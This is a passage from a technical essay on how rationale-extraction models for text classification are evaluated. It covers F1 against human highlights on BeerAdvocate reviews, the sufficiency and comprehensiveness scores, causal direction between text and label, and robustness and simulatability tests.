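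Llama 3.1 8B was the smallest version of a model released in 2024. Its scores are a poor guide to current language models, which are far better at following an instruction to consider only a beer's appearance. But a better model would still lack RNP's guarantee about excluded words. The language model reads the whole review before it answers, so the words it quotes may not be the ones that determined its prediction.

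## What agreement with human highlights can and cannot show

Researchers rely on rationale F1 because accuracy can't distinguish a good rationale from a meaningless code. Liu and colleagues' 2025 paper on A2I focuses on F1 for this reason. Some researchers also treat F1 as a measure of causality. In their 2023 paper on MCD, Liu and colleagues argue that annotators assign a label by looking at its causes in the text, so a rationale that overlaps with the annotators' highlights must contain those causes.

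The argument would suit a dataset in which the same person read each text, chose the label and highlighted the words behind the choice, but the BeerAdvocate data were not collected that way.

### Who gave the scores and who made the highlights

On BeerAdvocate, the scores and the highlights came from different people. Drinkers reviewed and scored beers they had tasted. Later, two beer experts hired by McAuley and colleagues made the highlights by assigning each sentence to one of the five aspects or marking it as ambiguous or irrelevant.

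The experts agreed closely on what each sentence was about, but they weren't asked which words explained the score. In one review, the sentence about appearance is "Dark brown with a light tan head, minimal lace and low retention." Its topic is clear, but a reader could hardly work out the score from it. Foam that fades quickly and leaves little trace on the glass is usually a fault, yet the drinker gave the beer's look 4 out of 5.

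It is also doubtful that the text causes the score at all. In *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) offer a rule of thumb that whichever of the text and the label came first is usually the cause, if the other was a response to it and the two don't merely share a common cause. They say the label comes first in review sentiment, because an opinion leads someone to write the review. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) treats star ratings of films in the same way.

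*Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts* (Lyu and Jin, 2023) distinguishes three ways a review can get its rating. The reviewer may choose a rating and then justify it in the text, the reviewer may describe the experience and then decide on a rating, or an outside annotator may infer the rating from the text. The text causes the label only in the last two cases, so the first violates the assumption behind MCD's theorem.

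Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, tried to estimate how common the first two histories are. They couldn't ask the reviewers, so they used the peak-end rule from psychology, which says that quick judgements depend mostly on an experience's most intense moment and its end. A program scored the sentiment of each sentence from 1 to 5. They inferred that the text came first if the star rating was closer to the average of all the sentence scores, and that the rating came first if it was closer to the midpoint between the scores of the most extreme sentence and the last one. By this test, the text came first in 56 per cent of Yelp reviews, 54 per cent of Amazon reviews and 39 per cent of app reviews.

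These figures depend on the accuracy of the rule and the sentence scores. One of the paper's examples is a four-star review whose sentences scored 4.57, 4.67, 4.53, 4.20 and 1.60. The average is 3.91 and the midpoint is 3.14, so the test indicates that the text came first. But the sentence that scored 1.60 is praise, recommending two dipping sauces "because one just won't do". If it had scored 4.5, the average would be 4.49 and the midpoint 4.59, and the test would barely favour either order.

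For beer, it is more natural to treat the smell as a common cause of the text and the score, which changes what an ideal selector should choose. Suppose the score records only whether the beer smelled good, the smell matches the beer's quality 90 per cent of the time, and the aroma text reports the smell correctly 90 per cent of the time. As before, the palate text matches the beer's quality 90 per cent of the time. After praise for the aroma, the score is positive with probability 0.9. This rises to 0.976 if the drinker also praised the palate and falls to 0.664 if the drinker criticised it.

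In this graph, unlike the simpler one, the palate text helps correct errors in the aroma text, so both MMI and MCD favour selecting the two remarks together. Selecting both lowers F1, although strictly neither remark causes the score.

Causes can also be defined by human judgement. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020) defines a word as causal if one would expect it to be a determining factor in assigning the label. Human highlights would then be the right standard if they marked the reasons for a label, but the beer experts judged only which topic the text was about. Their highlights are still useful because the most common spurious text in these reviews concerns the wrong aspect. A high F1 is therefore good evidence that the selector found remarks about the right aspect, but weaker evidence that it found the words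 that determine the label.

### How F1 can rise without a better reason

Lei and colleagues warned in 2016 that what counts as a rationale can be ambiguous, which makes selections hard to evaluate. The length of the highlights is one reason for the difficulty. In the review from the smoky bar, the sentence about the "malty cherry whiff" has 23 tokens, counting punctuation, and a sentence-level label highlights all of them. A selector that keeps only those three words has an F1 of 23 per cent. One that keeps only the first 11 tokens, where the drinker complains about doing a sniff test in smoky bars, has an F1 of 65 per cent, although none of those tokens describe how the beer smelled.

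Longer unbroken passages can therefore raise F1 without providing better evidence. Better training can also raise F1 without changing the criterion, as it apparently did for RNP.

F1 is also insensitive to small shortcuts. If people highlighted 16 tokens and the selector keeps 10 of them, F1 is 77 per cent. Replacing one of the 10 with a planted comma lowers F1 only to 69 per cent, even if the predictor now relies entirely on the comma.

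A low F1 against human highlights can indicate either a poor explanation or an accurate explanation of a poor model. Suppose a classifier judges aroma from remarks about the palate. A faithful explanation has to show those remarks, but the human highlights mark the remarks about aroma, so its F1 is zero. A post hoc method that showed the aroma remarks would score well while misrepresenting how the classifier works.

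Even when the selector keeps the right word, the predictor may use it wrongly. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) uses the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency to distinguish two kinds of spurious feature. A director's name in a film review is neither necessary nor sufficient for the label, because adding the name or replacing it with another leaves the sentiment unchanged. The word "not" is often necessary, since removing it can change the label, but it is not sufficient, because its effect depends on the other words.

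A model should ignore the director's name and use "not" in combination with the words around it. F1 can reveal when a model selects the name, since people wouldn't normally highlight it as a reason, but it can't reveal whether the model uses "not" correctly. If people highlighted "not bad", a selector that keeps both words gets full credit, whether the predictor treats the phrase as mild praise or treats every "not" as a sign of criticism.

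### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020, turns sufficiency and comprehensiveness into scores based on a model's output. Let $f$ be the probability that the model gives to a chosen label, $x$ the full text, $r$ the rationale and $x \setminus r$ the text without it. Then

$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r) \qquad\qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r)$$

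A good rationale has a sufficiency near zero and a high comprehensiveness. (Confusingly, a low sufficiency score means that the rationale is sufficient.)

Take a review in the simple beer graph that praises both aroma and palate. One model knows the correct probabilities, and the other has learned to use only the palate text:

| Model | Rationale | Full text | Rationale alone | Text without rationale | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
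|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Aroma | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.756 | 0 | 0.144 |
| Correct | Palate | 0.900 | 0.756 | 0.900 | 0.144 | 0 |
| Uses only palate | Aroma | 0.756 | 0.500 | 0.756 | 0.256 | 0 |
| Uses only palate | Palate | 0.756 | 0.756 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.256 |

The review and its label are the same in every row, but the better rationale is the aroma remark for the correct model and the palate remark for the biased one. Both measures therefore provide evidence about what a model uses, and about the data only if the model's probabilities are right. Even then, comprehensiveness favours including the spurious text, because adding the palate remark to the aroma remark raises the correct model's score from 0.144 to 0.4.

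Sufficiency is of little use for checking a system like RNP, because the predictor reads only the rationale and deleting the other words leaves its output unchanged. Even a rationale that is just a full stop gets a perfect score if the full stop encodes the label.

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested whether sufficiency identifies which human highlights are worth using in training. They fine-tuned four small language models on 14 tasks drawn from six datasets, with an extra loss term that pushed each model's attention towards the highlighted words. This improved average performance in only six to eight of the tasks, depending on the model. In one of the larger gains, BERT's classification F1 for recognising arguments rose by 14 per cent on unfamiliar topics but only 1 per cent on familiar ones.

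Kamp and colleagues expected highlights that were more sufficient by this measure to help more. Across datasets, the correlation for BERT was in the expected direction (−0.49), but it came from six data points and was not significant. Individual texts mostly showed the opposite pattern. Models tended to classify more texts correctly when the sufficiency score was very high, meaning the highlight alone was a poor substitute for the full text. Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency is a poor guide to which information to prioritise in training.

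Part of the pattern in individual texts follows from how the score is calculated. The score is the correct label's probability given the full text minus its probability given the highlight. A score of 0.8 is possible only if the model gives the correct label a probability of at least 0.8 on the full text, and a score of −0.8 only if that probability is at most 0.2. Texts with scores near 0.8 are therefore bound to be classified correctly, and those near −0.8 incorrectly, whatever the quality of the highlights. The lack of a reliable link between sufficiency and better training doesn't depend on this calculation.

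The study also shows how much highlights depend on who makes them. Several people highlighted each post in HateXplain, a set of online posts labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. Highlights that included every word anyone chose were mostly more useful in training than those that included only the words everyone chose. A selector's F1 on this data would depend on which version the researchers treated as correct.

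### A selector that makes the decision itself

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, argue that even sensible-looking rationales may fail to explain a decision. They describe how someone could build such a system:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts.
2. Build a selector that runs this classifier, then keeps the three most positive words if the prediction is positive or the three most negative words if it is negative.
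3. Train a predictor to reproduce the classifier's prediction from those words.
4. Train an ordinary neural selector to imitate the one from step 2.

Suppose the hidden classifier labels a film review negative because of the director's name. The selector picks out "dull", "slow" and "tedious", although the review contains more praise than criticism. A reader would wrongly conclude that the criticism, rather than the name, determined the classifier's output. If the review's label in the dataset is also negative, people may well have highlighted the same three words, so F1 could be high.

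Zheng and colleagues conclude that we can't treat the rationale as an explanation without understanding how the selector chose it. Complement control doesn't solve this, because the selector can keep all the relevant evidence and add a small cue that encodes the answer for the predictor.

Jacovi and Goldberg consider the same problem from the reader's perspective in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. People who see highlighted words assume that the system chose them for their meaning, as evidence for its decision. That assumption is wrong if the words' positions encode the label, or if the selector has already determined the label and picks words to match. An explanation can therefore be faithful in the narrow sense and still mislead its readers. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer a system that predicts before it selects the highlights, while Zheng and colleagues want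 the selection to come first.

Zheng and colleagues tested how well people could understand real selectors. They trained two systems on short film reviews, one with Lei and colleagues' original method and the other with mask values that could vary between zero and one. They then replaced single words with close synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative". People judged that 91 of 100 replacements preserved the sentiment, and that in each of those 91 cases the same rationale was adequate before and after the change.

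When replacing a word left the prediction unchanged, the rationale still changed in 22.6 per cent of cases with the original method and 33.5 per cent with the second. With the second method, more than 70 per cent of the changes affected words other than the one replaced. After seeing ten examples of the system's choices, graduate students who knew machine learning tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 out of 80 right, and guessing would give about 40.

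This evidence is weaker than the argument it supports. Most of the changed rationales differed by a single word, which does little harm if the old and new words are equally good evidence. The matching task was also very hard because the two sentences in each pair were nearly identical. People might predict a selector's choices much better on reviews that differ in substance.

Liu and colleagues (2025) reply that the problem is similar to the selection bias that A2I addresses. This answers the criticism when the selector uses a meaningless cue, but not in the example with three negative words, because those words are genuine evidence of a negative label and the attacker has no meaningless pattern to find.

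The data-centric view offers a better reply. If a rationale is meant to explain why a text has its label, its words only need to determine that label. How the selector found them doesn't matter, just as a human annotator's thought process doesn't. But anyone who accepts this reply has to give up the claim that the rationale explains how the system reached its decision.

### Evidence that needs no highlights

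Accuracy under changed conditions tests reliance on spurious text more directly than agreement with human highlights does. In Wang and Jordan's test with planted words, CAUSAL-REP was about as accurate on reviews without those words as on reviews with them. But CAUSAL-REP has no selector, so this result is about the features it learned and does not measure the quality of a rationale.

A fall in accuracy can have other causes. Joshi and colleagues tested models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, a task where models often rely on how many words the sentences share. Some pairs share most of their words even though the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. RoBERTa-large was right on 93.6 per cent of such pairs from the original dataset, but on only 56.2 per cent of those from HANS, a challenge set built to expose this reliance on shared words. For BERT-base, the figures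 were 82.5 and 12.9 per cent.

HANS also contains grammatical constructions that are rare in the training data, so the shortcut can't be the whole explanation. Similarly, beer reviews whose aspect ratings disagree are useful for detecting reliance on the wrong aspect, but they may also be harder to classify for other reasons.

*Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen et al., 2022) tests the selector more directly by inserting distracting text into the input. If the selector leaves this text out, the predictor never sees it. Selection showed some promise as a defence, but it worked poorly when the selector was sensitive to the position or wording of the added text. Training on human highlights didn't always improve the results, which is another reason not to treat agreement with highlights as a measure of robustness. However, a selector that leaves out the distracting text may still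 choose text that was correlated with the label in training.

Planted shortcuts test that weakness, and the experimenters know that the planted token is not a real reason. The selection rates for planted punctuation are therefore better evidence about shortcuts than F1 is. But telling a comma from a remark about aroma is much easier than telling a remark about palate from one about aroma, so success with commas may not carry over to the natural correlations in reviews.

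A good explanation of a model should also help people predict what the model will do next. INVRAT's human test didn't measure this, because it asked people to guess which aspect a rationale described. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested this with a language model, GPT-5-mini, in place of people. Three smaller language models answered questions about short passages. GPT-5-mini saw a model's answer to one question, then predicted that model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer.

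The test used 1,204 pairs of questions. The table shows how much each type of explanation changed the share of exactly correct predictions:

| Explanation | Change across the three models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Most important token | −1.1 to +0.6 |
| Most important sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| Top-ranked evidence reworded by a language model | +1.7 to +2.4 |
| Explanation written after the answer | +2.8 to +4.5 |
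| Reasoning written before the answer | +18.4 to +24.0 |

Single tokens were almost useless, and using three helped only slightly. This suggests that scattered words make poor explanations even when they affect the model's prediction, which supports the usual preference for unbroken passages in rationales. The more fluent rewording did much worse than quoting the most important sentence.

However, better prediction doesn't necessarily mean better understanding of the model. Reasoning written by Llama 3 improved predictions of Llama 3's own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Much of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage and the question, which would help anyone predict any competent model's answers.

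The experiment also used explanations of question-answering models, not rationales from trained selectors. To test causal and cooperative selectors in a similar way, researchers could show people several reviews with an aroma classifier's rationales and predictions, then change only the palate remark in a new review. People who understand the classifier should be able to tell whether its prediction would change.
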